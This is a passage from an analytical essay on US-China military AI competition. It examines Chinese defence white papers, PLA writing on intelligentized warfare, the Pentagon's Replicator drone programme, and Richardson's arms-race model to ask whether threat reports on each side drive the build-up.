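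The last reply is that the official documents are too mild. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that America's adversaries are counting on it to underestimate them, and that the 2026 threat assessment does so on cyber attacks and on China's strategy towards Taiwan. It still rates the assessment above the analysis in the two recent strategies. The game supports part of the argument. In the original table, misplaced restraint leaves a state worse off than needless racing, so an analyst who is unsure has some reason to err on the side of alarm. But the table covers only one round. If Beijing answers an exaggerated report with a real programme, the American analyst's mistake becomes harder to detect, because next year's report will be closer to the truth.

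## Chinese documents that name the United States

American reports can feed a spiral only if Chinese officials see American policy as a threat and build up their forces in response. Their views are harder to document than American ones, because the Chinese government publishes little about American forces and often avoids naming the United States. Its public texts on AI and defence include a 2017 industrial plan, a 2019 defence white paper (a formal statement of government policy), a 2021 proposal to a United Nations conference and a 2025 white paper on arms control. Chinese officers, engineers and scholars write about the United States far more freely.

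### From "developed countries" to "a certain country"

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, wrote in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) that "the world's major developed countries" were treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and national security, and that China had to take the initiative too. The plan does not mention the United States. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

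American intelligence agencies say that Beijing wants to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. That is a fair reading of the final target in the State Council's plan, but most of the plan concerns factories, hospitals, courts, schools and care for the elderly. One of its six main tasks is military-civil fusion, under which the State Council wanted AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment, and civilian researchers to join defence projects. The council also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

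The State Council Information Office, which publishes China's white papers, was much blunter in *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019). It wrote that the United States had "provoked and intensified competition among major countries", sharply increased its defence spending and "undermined global strategic stability". It also accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" through new technology and new ways of organising its forces.

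In the white paper's next paragraph, the office wrote that military use of AI, quantum technology and big data was "gathering pace" and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". It blamed no country for this trend and did not say that American AI was the danger, though a reader can easily conclude that it is. It warned that China faced "technology surprise" and a widening technological gap, and conceded that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries".

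The Federation of American Scientists noted in *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* that the previous defence white paper, from 2015, contained no such criticism of Washington. A commentary in Small Wars Journal called the 2015 paper "blandly reassuring" and described its successor as a detailed answer to the American security strategy of 2017 and defence strategy of 2018. The newer paper's wording supports this interpretation, since the complaint begins with the statement that the United States "has adjusted its national security and defense strategies". Of these papers, the newer one is the clearest case of a Chinese policy text responding to American ones.

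The evidence that China also responded through its defence budget is weaker. Beijing planned to raise defence spending by 7.5 per cent in 2019, and SpaceWar's *China eyes high tech army says US undermines global stability* reported that the increases had slowed along with the economy. An analysis in War on the Rocks found no fundamental change in the military strategy that the white paper described. Beijing may have moved money towards AI within a slower-growing budget, but the public total cannot show whether it did.

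Two years later, the Chinese government returned to general language. The foreign ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) does not name the United States, though diplomats would have known which country it meant. It asks "countries, especially major countries" to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage", which is almost exactly what the 2019 white paper had accused the United States of seeking. It also objects to "overstretching the notion of national security" and to "man-made barriers" in technology, both familiar Chinese complaints about American export controls.

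In November 2025 the State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. The office wrote that "a certain country seeks absolute strategic superiority", strengthens its alliances in Asia and places medium-range missiles there. The office added that this country had withdrawn from two missile treaties and was building a missile defence system called Golden Dome. The passage does not name the United States, but a footnote gives the full names of the treaties, both of which were between the United States and the Soviet Union.

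In the part on military AI, the office described drone swarms and AI-assisted systems in recent wars as a worldwide change. It opposed "deliberately created sci-tech barriers" without saying who had created them, and did not use the phrase "a certain country" there. It said that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" and, in the same sentence, that China was developing military AI in line with global military trends and its own security needs.

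Those two statements are compatible if China is modernising in parallel with everyone else. But the United States does much to set the global trend, so following the trend can amount to following the United States. The denial is also weak evidence, since few governments would admit to racing.

The Chinese government tends to name the United States when it explains its own military needs or states facts such as the two countries' relative defence spending, and to use general terms when it wants other countries to support a proposal. There are exceptions. The 2019 white paper names the United States in some passages, but its complaint about reconnaissance refers to "countries from outside the region", which according to War on the Rocks mainly means the United States. The 2025 paper names the United States, Britain and Australia when it condemns their nuclear submarine agreement.

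Tact may also explain some of the wording. The two countries' presidents had agreed a trade truce about four weeks before the 2025 paper appeared, and the American security strategy published a few days later was softer on China too. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, argues that the 2019 paper presented the quarrel as one between the United States and the international community because Beijing wanted to avoid confronting Washington alone.

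### Where the parallel fails

The claim that each government cites the other's AI as a critical threat is therefore much better supported for the United States than for China. American intelligence officials rank China as the most capable competitor in AI. The Chinese papers accuse the United States of destabilising the world through alliances, missiles, nuclear policy and cyber attacks, but they describe military AI mostly as a trend that China has to keep up with. In 2019, the State Council Information Office called the movement for Taiwanese independence the "gravest immediate threat" to peace in the Taiwan Strait.

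China also has no known public counterpart to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. The State Council Information Office counts ten white papers on national defence since 1995, most recently in 2019. They mainly describe China's own policy and forces, and the 2019 paper has only a few sentences on the United States. They do not go through American AI programmes one by one, as the Pentagon does for China. Beijing does publish an annual report on human rights in the United States, so it has no general objection to writing about its rival every year.

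Part of the difference comes from how the two countries are governed. The Pentagon has to persuade Congress for funding, and Congress orders reports to help it decide. The Chinese Communist Party does not need to win a public argument over the military budget. Chinese planners can also learn a great deal about American AI from the Pentagon's published strategies and budget requests, while American analysts have much less information about Chinese AI and must piece it together.

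The absence of public Chinese threat reports is therefore poor evidence that Chinese officials are unafraid. It does mean that Beijing has no visible equivalent of the mechanism described earlier, in which a public report raises alarm that secures funding. If fear of American AI drives Chinese purchases, it probably does so through classified assessments and professional debate inside the armed forces.

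### Intelligentized warfare

The debate within the PLA concerns three successive stages. Mechanization gives an army tanks, ships and aircraft. Informationization connects sensors, commanders and weapons through networks, so that a radar on one ship can guide a missile from another. In these two stages, people still do most of the interpreting and deciding. Intelligentization adds software that interprets the data, proposes decisions and steers machines.

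The 2019 white paper made this last stage, intelligentization, part of official policy when it called to "speed up the development of intelligent military". It set 2020 as the date for largely completing mechanization, 2035 for basically completing military modernization and the middle of the century for "world-class forces", but gave no separate date for intelligentization. It also said the PLA had not finished mechanizing and urgently needed better information systems, so the PLA was pursuing the third stage before completing the first two.

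In a 2016 article, Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University explained why China was in a hurry to develop military AI. Hu argued that a country can close a gap in mechanization by buying new equipment, and can gradually close one in information systems with time and scale, but that a country behind in AI may face a war before it has caught up. "Once we can't catch up," Hu wrote, "we may never catch up."

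Like the American commission's warnings, this argument relies on making falling behind look disastrous. It also assumes that a lead in AI will last, which the rapid progress of Chinese language models in 2024 gives reason to doubt.

Chinese arguments for intelligentized warfare drew on American and Russian plans from early on. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, finds that Chinese writers on the subject often cite the two countries as precedents. One Chinese text cites a 2013 American roadmap for robotics and a 2014 Russian plan for military robots.

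### What Chinese specialists say about American AI

In *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, Zeng tested how much the United States matters in this debate. Zeng searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title and found 140 from 1988 to 2022, totalling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Zeng reviewed each article and used software to count words and find those that appeared next to "USA". Most of the authors worked at military institutes, universities and companies.

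Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, which was named more often than all other countries combined. The authors measured China against it, treated it as a model and worried about it. They wanted China to catch up and seldom wrote of overtaking, although many American commentators at the time claimed China had already won. Some of the Chinese authors thought Israel and Russia were also ahead of China in putting military AI to practical use.

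The timing of the articles is Zeng's most useful evidence. The first, from 1988, described American decision-support software and urged China to "have some sense of urgency". Almost no others appeared until 2015. In late 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced what became known as the Third Offset strategy, a plan to preserve the American military lead through new technology. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat a top professional at the board game Go. The most cited article in the collection explained how AlphaGo worked and what it might do for military command.

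The White House also published two papers on AI in 2016, which many Chinese strategists took as a sign that Washington had made AI a national strategy. Zeng argues that Beijing then copied the approach in its 2017 plan, and cites analysts who found close similarities between the plan and the White House papers.

If Zeng is right, the American actions that alarmed Chinese specialists most were a military strategy, a research plan and AlphaGo, a commercial program that played a board game. None of these was a report about the danger from China. This supports the idea of a security dilemma, since American efforts to stay ahead made Chinese specialists feel less safe. It gives less support to the narrower claim that threat reports feed the race, because AlphaGo would have caused a shock even if Washington had published no warnings about China.

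Interest in AI rose almost everywhere after 2015 because the technology had started to work, so the increase in these figures might have happened without Hagel's strategy. Articles that mention the United States often may also do so more from admiration than fear, and 50 of the 140 did not mention it at all. Zeng concludes that anxiety on both sides has led both to invest more, but word counts cannot show what the PLA bought or why.

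Zeng found little caution in the collection. One exception was an article by Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that hasty adoption of AI could bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Bresnick found far more doubt, but had chosen articles because they discussed obstacles. An engineer can also list many technical problems and still urge the army to adopt AI quickly. Zeng's search for titles containing the words "intelligent" and "military" probably favoured enthusiasts.

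Other Chinese scholars work directly from American strategy papers. Liu and Li (2024) cite American documents from 2014 to 2023 in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* ("The Trend towards AI in US Military Strategy and Its Impact"), an article in the journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. They attribute the American turn to AI to the new technology itself, Washington's belief that its military lead is shrinking, and a long American tradition of seeking victory through technology. They predict that this turn will push other countries to make similar changes, and advise China to watch closely and prepare.

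This advice is an example of action and reaction, although the article does not show that the Chinese government followed it. Liu and Li also make American forces sound more capable than they are. They write that precision strikes let the United States achieve military aims with almost no civilian deaths, which the record of American drone strikes does not support. They list NSCAI among the main bodies responsible for AI in the Pentagon's structure, but it only gave advice and had closed in 2021. A Chinese reader could therefore mistake its recommendations for government policy.

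Zhu (2021), in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* ("The Challenges of Militarized AI and Possible US-China Responses"), explicitly applies the security dilemma to military AI. Zhu, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues that AI leaves commanders less time to think in a crisis. As evidence, Zhu cites a war game by RAND, an American research organisation, in which the United States and China had deployed many uncrewed systems in East Asia. The players lost control of events and ended up in a local war.

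Zhu attributes the other three causes of the dilemma to the United States: its use of AI in nuclear-capable bombers, its mistaken belief that China wants to overturn the international order, and its hasty attempts to cut technological ties. Zhu says little about how China's actions frighten Washington, although a security dilemma involves fear on both sides. The Pentagon's reports are lopsided in the other direction, with little about how American actions frighten Beijing.

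Cai and Zhang (2024), in *Escaping the Trap*, give more attention to both governments. They write that Washington identifies China as a strategic competitor and wants to keep its lead in AI, while Beijing sees American AI weapons as a way to contain China and upset the strategic balance. They argue that AI changes the traditional arms race because information travels faster and governments have to reassess the advantages and drawbacks of their choices. Governments that keep to their old tactics could fall into five traps, each of which makes the others worse. Cai and Zhang propose letting competition and cooperation coexist, which assumes that fear and habit drive the race. If the two governments want incompatible things, the traps would probably return.

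### A contract figure crosses the Pacific

A year later Cai, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, published *超越"修昔底德陷阱"?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?", 2025). The title refers to the theory that a rising power and an established one tend to drift into war. Cai argued that the Pentagon's investment in AI was expanding rapidly, citing a rise in US government contracts related to AI from about $355 million in 2022 to about $4.6 billion by August 2023, an increase of nearly 1,200 per cent.

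Cai's footnote cites an article in the American magazine TIME, whose headline described the US military's investments in AI as "skyrocketing". TIME took the figures from a Brookings Institution study of federal contracts. The $4.6 billion was the contracts' potential value, the most the government could pay if it used every option in them. The money it had actually committed rose by roughly 160 per cent, from $261 million to $675 million. That is still fast growth, but $675 million is less than one sixth of the sum Cai gave.

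The gap is large because a contract can have a very high ceiling even if the government orders little under it. The Brookings figures also covered the whole federal government, although the Pentagon accounted for most of the total. The TIME headline blurred the difference between possible and actual spending, and Cai's article left it out. Nothing suggests that Cai meant to mislead. The article goes on to argue that trade, shared risks and contact between researchers will restrain the rivalry.

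Cai also cites $25.2 billion in the Pentagon's 2025 budget for programmes that include AI and autonomous systems. The Pentagon's own request for AI that year was about $1.8 billion. The larger figure counts the full budget of each programme, though AI may be only a part of it. Zhu used a narrower measure, the Pentagon's investment in AI, which rose from about $600 million in fiscal year 2016 to $927 million in 2020. A Chinese official could therefore conclude from Zhu that American military AI spending had grown by about half in four years, or from Cai that it had grown thirteenfold in one.

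There is no sign that any Chinese official acted on the $4.6 billion figure. The example shows how a claim can grow as people repeat it, as the one about intelligentized warfare may have done before it reached Washington. American threat reports also reach China. Cai quotes the commission's call for the US government to be ready to win the AI competition, and offers it as proof that the technology is intensifying the rivalry. Cai also quotes the commission's advice against cutting all technological ties with China, so Chinese readers of the article see its more moderate advice too.

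### Diplomacy or evidence

Sceptics object that public Chinese texts are written for foreigners and reveal little about what Beijing intends. The Chinese government wrote in 2019 that its white paper was meant to help the international community understand China's defence. The Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, in *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, argues that China made its 2021 proposal to present itself as a responsible power. Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025) notes that the 2025 white paper commits China to no limits on specific weapons. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, warns that the white paper may disappoint readers who hoped for openness about Chinese nuclear forces.

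The objection has some merit, but analysts can compare these texts with what Chinese specialists write for one another. In 2019 the government admitted that the PLA lagged far behind. Zeng and Bresnick both found military authors telling their colleagues the same, so the admission was more than a show of modesty for foreign readers. Bresnick also describes worries within China about unreliable systems, which lend some support to the 2021 request that countries avoid the "premature use" of risky technology.

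Chinese diplomats' claim that China is not in an arms race is harder to support. Wang Li, of the state-owned defence company China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the leading military powers expected the next arms race to be an "intelligent race", and concluded that China "urgently needs to catch up". The diplomats and the engineers who call for faster progress may both be sincere, but a foreign government will plan for what the engineers want.

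Even these articles are not secret, and censorship may have shaped them, as it may have shaped the ones Bresnick read. Zeng cautions that the authors do not speak for the PLA, and an engineer at a defence electronics company benefits if the PLA buys more AI.

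## Replicator and the drone build-up on both sides

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years. She justified it by pointing to China, so it tests the thesis more directly than most American programmes do. In the launch speech, she said China's greatest advantage was mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." VOA, the US government's broadcaster, repeated the line in an editorial. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* quotes Hicks's plan to counter the PLA's mass "with mass of our own".

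Hicks was responding to how many ships, missiles and people China had, rather than to its AI, and autonomy was a way to offset those numbers. Fear of a rival can therefore drive a government towards military AI even if the rival's own AI does not worry it much.

### Thousands in two years

Hicks explained the plan in a second speech on 6 September 2023. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), the Pentagon would field systems "at a scale of multiple thousands", on land, at sea and in the air, within 18 to 24 months, which put the deadline at August 2025. The systems had to be "attritable", the Pentagon's term for cheap enough to lose.

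Hicks said Replicator's drones would "help a determined defender stop a larger aggressor". In Jervis's terms, that describes a defensive weapon. But a drone that can sink an invasion ship can also sink a ship guarding its own harbour, so a Chinese planner could not rely on the drones being used only for defence.

Hicks asked for no new money for Replicator's first year. The Pentagon took funds from programmes that were spending slowly, and included the second year's share in its 2025 budget request. The total was about $1 billion, split roughly evenly between the two years, so Replicator cost less than a tenth of one per cent of the Pentagon's budget each year. This was far less than the $8 billion a year that the 2021 commission had wanted for AI research.

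In their insider account, *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), Hicks and her speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, write that their main motive for Replicator was to deter China while the PLA was modernising quickly. They also wanted to reform the Pentagon, which often failed to buy promising prototypes in quantity. The order of events suggests that reform mattered a great deal. In June 2023 an adviser, Joy Shanaberger, proposed that senior leaders concentrate on one big bet to prove that the department could move fast. The team called the idea a "Trojan Horse" and later "The Thing". Hicks chose uncrewed systems from several candidates only after that proposal.

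China still influenced the choice. The American command responsible for the Pacific had recently put such systems at the top of its list of equipment to get sooner. General David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, said in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that he had concluded years earlier that China could out-produce the United States and that robots would let a smaller force be in more places. The rivalry gave the reformers an argument that nobody in Washington would oppose. Without it, they might have picked other equipment or failed to find the money. Hicks and Sherman have an interest in making the programme look good, but they gain little by inventing a bureaucratic motive for it.

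The Pentagon announced Replicator's intent and timetable but kept most of its systems secret so that the PLA could not copy them or prepare for them. Hicks and Sherman write that the team saw deterrent value in the announcement, and that intelligence experts helped choose the wording with the PLA in mind. This approach was sensible if the deterrence model is right but poor if the spiral model is right, since Chinese planners learned that thousands of weapons were coming but not what the weapons could do.

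Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, and deliveries began in May 2024. One was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that can be launched from land, ships and aircraft, according to Air University's *Defense Community Increasing Pace of Innovation Hicks Says*. A second group, announced in November 2024, focused more on software that lets different drones communicate and work together.

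The drones arrived late. T.S. Allen, who directed this part of Replicator until mid-2025, told Brookings that hundreds had reached troops by then and thousands more were on contract. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also gives the figure of hundreds, citing a former official. Hicks and Sherman left office in January 2025 and say they do not know whether industry caught up by the deadline. They also say that thousands had become a modest target, because Russia, Ukraine and Iran were each making tens of thousands of expendable drones a month.

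### From Replicator to a new command

The Trump administration changed Replicator's name and management more than its direction. In 2025 the drone programme moved to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. The Wall Street Journal reported that delays were one reason for the move. Replicator's second phase, defence against small drones, went to a separate task force, which made its first purchase in January 2026.

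US spending plans grew quickly in 2025. In April Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate's armed services committee, proposed spending $5 billion a year on Replicator. In July Congress passed a budget law that, according to analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, included at least $7.7 billion for cheap precision weapons and the means to make them. One of the analysts, Michael Horowitz, had helped design Replicator. In November the army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, said the army alone wanted at least a million drones within two to three years.

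Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, went further on 30 September 2026 and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead the command and that it will have some of the powers of an armed service. The Pentagon is also creating career paths for troops who specialise in robots. Under an internal memo of 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. A command of this type needs legislation, but the two officials who signed the memo added that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

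Hegseth presented the command as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. He told the audience that "Ukraine's lesson" was the need for a system built to adapt. The reasons Vincent reports do not include China. Three years earlier, Hicks had put China first and mentioned Ukraine in passing. Hegseth may have been following the administration's softer line on Beijing, but the build-up also had enough support by then that its advocates no longer needed China to justify it.

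### Swarms, submarines and contracts in China

Beijing has not announced an equivalent of Replicator with a public target and deadline. Outsiders learn about Chinese programmes mostly from tests, parades and procurement notices.

China and the United States must both have been developing drone swarms before either could react to the other's record. In November 2016 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) publicised a swarm of 67 small drones. In January 2017 the Pentagon revealed that fighter jets had released 103 tiny Perdix drones over California the previous October. That June, CETC flew 119. These tests look like a contest because each newly announced swarm was larger than the last, and the companies and officials involved surely noticed. But about seven months is too short to develop a swarm from nothing.

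Later Chinese systems look more like weapons. In 2020 a CETC institute tested a truck that fires loitering munitions from a block of tubes. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed large uncrewed submarines and jet drones intended to fly beside crewed fighters. The Jiu Tian, a large drone that its makers say can release swarms of smaller ones, first flew in December 2025. These tests and displays show that the machines exist, but not how many the PLA will buy.

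Contracts give a better idea of what the PLA wants. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found 343 contracts for AI equipment among tens of thousands of PLA purchasing records from 2020. Many were for autonomous vehicles and for software that analyses intelligence. The paper estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, in the same range as the Pentagon on comparable definitions. A later study from the same centre counted more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024. The two studies used different methods, so comparing their counts does not measure growth, and neither covers secret purchases.

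China also has an advantage in commercial drone manufacturing, which doesn't appear in military budgets. Hicks and Sherman write that DJI, a Chinese company, had nearly cornered the commercial market for small drones and many of their components. American forces wanted small drones, but the supply chain ran through their main rival. Pentagon planners have to count even the factories that make camera drones for farmers and film crews as capacity that China could use in a war.

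The clearest Chinese references to Replicator come from state television. Three days after Hicks's first speech, China Central Television broadcast a programme called "Pentagon Launches 'Replicator' Plan Against China", in which a hologram of Hicks stood beside the presenter. A year later, the broadcaster devoted half an hour to what it called the plan's "conspiracy" and showed text from the launch speech on screen. Other Chinese commentary dismissed Replicator as "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy".

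The American announcement reached China, and at least some of the coverage treated it as hostile. But no known Chinese contract or budget cites Replicator, so a link between alarm and drone purchases has not been shown. Commentators who called the plan a fantasy were not obviously afraid of it, and television is a poor guide to what PLA planners think. The planners may have taken the programme far more seriously than the broadcasters did, or may already have been buying similar drones.

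### Richardson's equations

Between the world wars, Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, modeled how two countries' arms build-ups could drive each other. His model shows why small changes in fear can matter a great deal and why they are hard to detect.

Let x be the American stock of some weapon and y the Chinese stock. Richardson assumed that three things change them over time:

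American stock: dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Chinese stock: dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The left side is the rate at which each stock grows, here in units per year. A country adds k units a year for every unit its rival holds, so k measures how strongly it reacts to the rival. The number a measures how much cost slows the build-up, since a country with many weapons must pay to keep and replace them. The last term, g, is a fixed grievance that covers ambition as well as old resentments. It makes a country arm by the same amount whatever the rival holds.

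The stocks come to rest when growth is zero. If both countries have the same k, a and g, they end up with equal stocks, so kx − ax + g = 0 and x = g/(a − k). Suppose g is 10, a is 0.5 and k is 0.40. Each country settles at 10/0.10, or 100 units. Now let k rise to 0.45. The resting level becomes 10/0.05, or 200. The countries have become one eighth more sensitive to each other and their arsenals have doubled, because the result depends on the narrow gap between k and a. If k exceeds a there is no resting level at all, and both stocks grow until something outside the equations stops them, such as a treaty, a financial crisis or a war. (The same happens if k equals a and g is above zero.)

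A threat report could raise k by listing the rival's new drones and urging the government to match them, or raise g by portraying the rival as hostile regardless of what it builds. One country's reports are enough to affect both arsenals. If the American k rises to 0.45 while the Chinese k stays at 0.40, the United States settles at about 136 units and China at about 129. China ends up with 29 per cent more weapons, although its officials have not become any more fearful or ambitious. This one-sided case is relevant because public threat reports about the other side's AI are much more common in the United States than in China.

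But other changes produce the same result as a rise in fear.

| Change, for both countries | k | a | g | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.40 | 0.50 | 10 | 100 |
| Stronger reaction to the rival | 0.45 | 0.50 | 10 | 200 |
| Cheaper weapons | 0.40 | 0.45 | 10 | 200 |
| Deeper grievance | 0.40 | 0.50 | 20 | 200 |

Cheaper drones and stronger reactions even produce the same stocks in every year, because only the difference between a and k matters when the countries are alike. An analyst with exact totals for both arsenals over twenty years could not tell from them which of the two had happened.

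The change is also slow. When k rises from 0.40 to 0.45, stocks of 100 at first grow by only 5 units a year and take about 14 years to get halfway to 200. Even if a threat report set off this doubling, spending data would show no sudden jump after the report.

Nobody has measured k for American and Chinese military AI, because the relevant figures are secret and there are few years of data. Richardson described his model as what people would do if they did not stop to think. Officials sometimes do stop to think, and can decide to react less.

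### Is it an arms race?

Growth of 5 per cent a year would not count as an arms race under the test that Scharre applied in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. The test comes from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 treated growth in military spending of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, as normal. In an arms race, the rate exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

Scharre thought the United States and China met some of Wallace's conditions for an arms race, since their capabilities are roughly comparable and their defence policies depend heavily on each other. They did not meet the condition that military spending grow abnormally fast. Bloomberg Government estimated the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget, which was too little to cause such growth.

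That figure is out of date. In its request for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon gave autonomy its own section for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion, about 1.4 per cent of the total. For fiscal 2027 it asked for roughly $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone, between 3 and 4 per cent of a defence request of about $1.5 trillion. The group had received a few hundred million dollars the year before. These are requests, and most of the group's money depended on a separate budget bill. Bloomberg counted AI research, while the newer figures include airframes, boats and engines that contain no AI, but this difference in definition cannot account for an increase of this size.

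The total American defence request for 2027 was more than 40 per cent above the previous year's, far above Wallace's threshold. China's announced defence budget rose by about 7 per cent in both 2025 and 2026, which is faster than Wallace's normal rate but too slow to count as an arms race, unless Beijing is hiding much faster growth. Wallace required abnormal growth on both sides, so the rivalry still fails the test on public figures. It also does not clearly meet his requirement that each side's growth be a response to the other. The American request included missile defence, ships and ammunition, which the administration wanted for reasons that went well beyond China.

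Scharre's conclusion that there is no AI arms race therefore still holds, but the main argument for it has weakened. In 2021, the budget was so small that talk of an arms race was easy to dismiss. US spending may now meet the American half of the definition, so the remaining questions are how much China is spending and what is causing the spending on both sides.

In *Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Dynamics'*, Shkurti Özdemir (2024) reached a similar conclusion to Wallace's but applied a different condition, calling the rivalry an "AI arms competition" because neither government is willing to start a direct war, at least in the short term. But the United States and the Soviet Union raced for decades without fighting each other directly, so a low risk of war does not rule out an arms race.

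The more useful part of Shkurti Özdemir's book compares three explanations of why states arm, taken from the scholar Barry Buzan. Under the action-reaction model, states arm because their rivals do. Under the domestic structure model, companies, armed services and politicians within each state keep the build-up going. Under the technological imperative model, states adopt new technology because it exists and they don't want to be without it. Shkurti Özdemir finds some support for all three and concludes that technology is the main force. In Richardson's terms, that would mean a modest k and large changes in a and g.

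Scharre warned that haste can do harm even without an arms race, and gave the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. The Osprey was behind schedule in the late 1990s, and its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. A programme manager blamed the pressure to meet a funding deadline. Replicator also had a public deadline, but Hicks said the team saved time by running approvals in parallel and did not start production before designs were finished. Nothing public contradicts this, but much of the programme is secret.

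### Other reasons to buy drones

The war in Ukraine is the strongest rival explanation for Replicator. Allen had worked on Ukraine before joining Replicator and told Brookings it was frustrating that Ukrainian forces had drones everywhere while American units had almost none. One American brigade commander took over a formation that had no modern drones. Ukrainian troops were already using Switchblades, and Aditi Kumar, former second-in-command at the Pentagon's technology office, recalled that Switchblade production was still in single digits. Air University's *Hicks Discusses Future Character of Warfare in London Keynote Address* (December 2024) reports Hicks saying that the war had accelerated the use of cheap autonomous systems and that the Pentagon had embraced the trend through Replicator.

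The choice of weapons also suggests that the war in Ukraine influenced the programme. A Switchblade 600 flies about 40 kilometres, which suits a land war in Europe better than the distances of the Pacific. The programme's uncrewed boats are much better suited to a war with China. Ukraine cannot be the only reason, because Berger became interested in robots around 2017 from studying China. Most likely, China first motivated some officers, and the war in Ukraine then persuaded everyone else that the idea worked.

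Low prices also drive the build-up. Ukrainian workshops build small attack drones for a few hundred dollars each, largely from parts developed for hobbyists. When a weapon becomes that cheap, armies buy more of it even if their fears stay the same. Cheap drones also force an opponent to spend on other defences, because it can't afford to keep shooting them down with expensive missiles. The memo on the new command lists "winning the cost exchange" as part of the command's mission. This pressure comes from other countries' weapons, but not necessarily China's. The officials who chose drone defence for Replicator's second phase were thinking mostly of Iran and the groups it arms in the Middle East.

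Companies and armed services have their own reasons to favour the build-up. The Pentagon considered more than 500 firms for Replicator and gave contracts to over 30, three quarters of them outside the traditional defence industry. Many of these firms depended on investors who wanted to see large orders. When other executives complained anonymously about the programme in December 2023, a senior executive at the drone maker Anduril publicly told them to help or be quiet. Anduril's co-founder, Palmer Luckey, attended Hegseth's speech in September 2026 and will help run another project that Hegseth announced there, about the future of war.

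The army ordered its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command in a memo dated 1 October 2026, one day after Hegseth's announcement (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). The army may have wanted to keep control of its drones, but it may also have been carrying out the plan, since every service will set up a component of the new command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) gives a plainer motive for the whole reorganisation: the Pentagon buys equipment more slowly than technology changes.

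The US armed services have often resisted drones. Robert Gates, defence secretary from 2006 to 2011, struggled to persuade air force leaders that remotely piloted aircraft belonged in their future. The navy spent years developing a carrier-based strike drone, then turned the project into a tanker to refuel crewed jets. If the services had bought whatever their suppliers offered, the United States would have had large drone fleets long before 2023. Senior officials had to press the services to overcome this resistance, and they cited China to make their case.

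The best evidence for separating reaction to the rival from these other causes would be a change on one side that has nothing to do with the other side. Suppose China added 20 units in Richardson's model because a new factory had opened. The United States would begin to add 8 more units a year than it otherwise would if the American k is 0.40, and no extra units if k is zero. A corruption purge that delayed Chinese programmes, or a budget deadlock in Washington, could provide such a test. The Pentagon spent the whole of fiscal 2025 under a stopgap law that largely froze its budget lines. If Chinese drone orders then slowed, that would be a sign of reaction, although American drone money resumed so soon that the effect might not be visible.

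Turkey, Poland and India offer a comparison because they are not parties to the US-China rivalry over AI, yet all three have bought or built large numbers of drones. If their purchases grew as fast as American and Chinese purchases after 2022, cheap technology and the lessons of Ukraine would explain most of the increase. If American and Chinese purchases grew faster, the rivalry might explain some of the difference, but so might the two countries' greater wealth and bigger drone industries.

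Researchers could also look for a reaction to Replicator in Chinese purchases. If China was reacting, it should have begun buying equipment that defeats swarms, such as jammers, lasers and cheap interceptors, after August 2023. The Georgetown collection of contracts covers the months before and after that date. Orders for this equipment would not be conclusive, because the PLA watched the war in Ukraine as closely as the Pentagon did and needs the same defences against anyone's drones. A Chinese planning document that named Replicator and proposed funding to counter it would be far stronger evidence. Such evidence already exists on the American side, in Hicks's speeches and in her later account with Sherman.

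## Taiwan and the objection that aims, not fear, drive the rivalry

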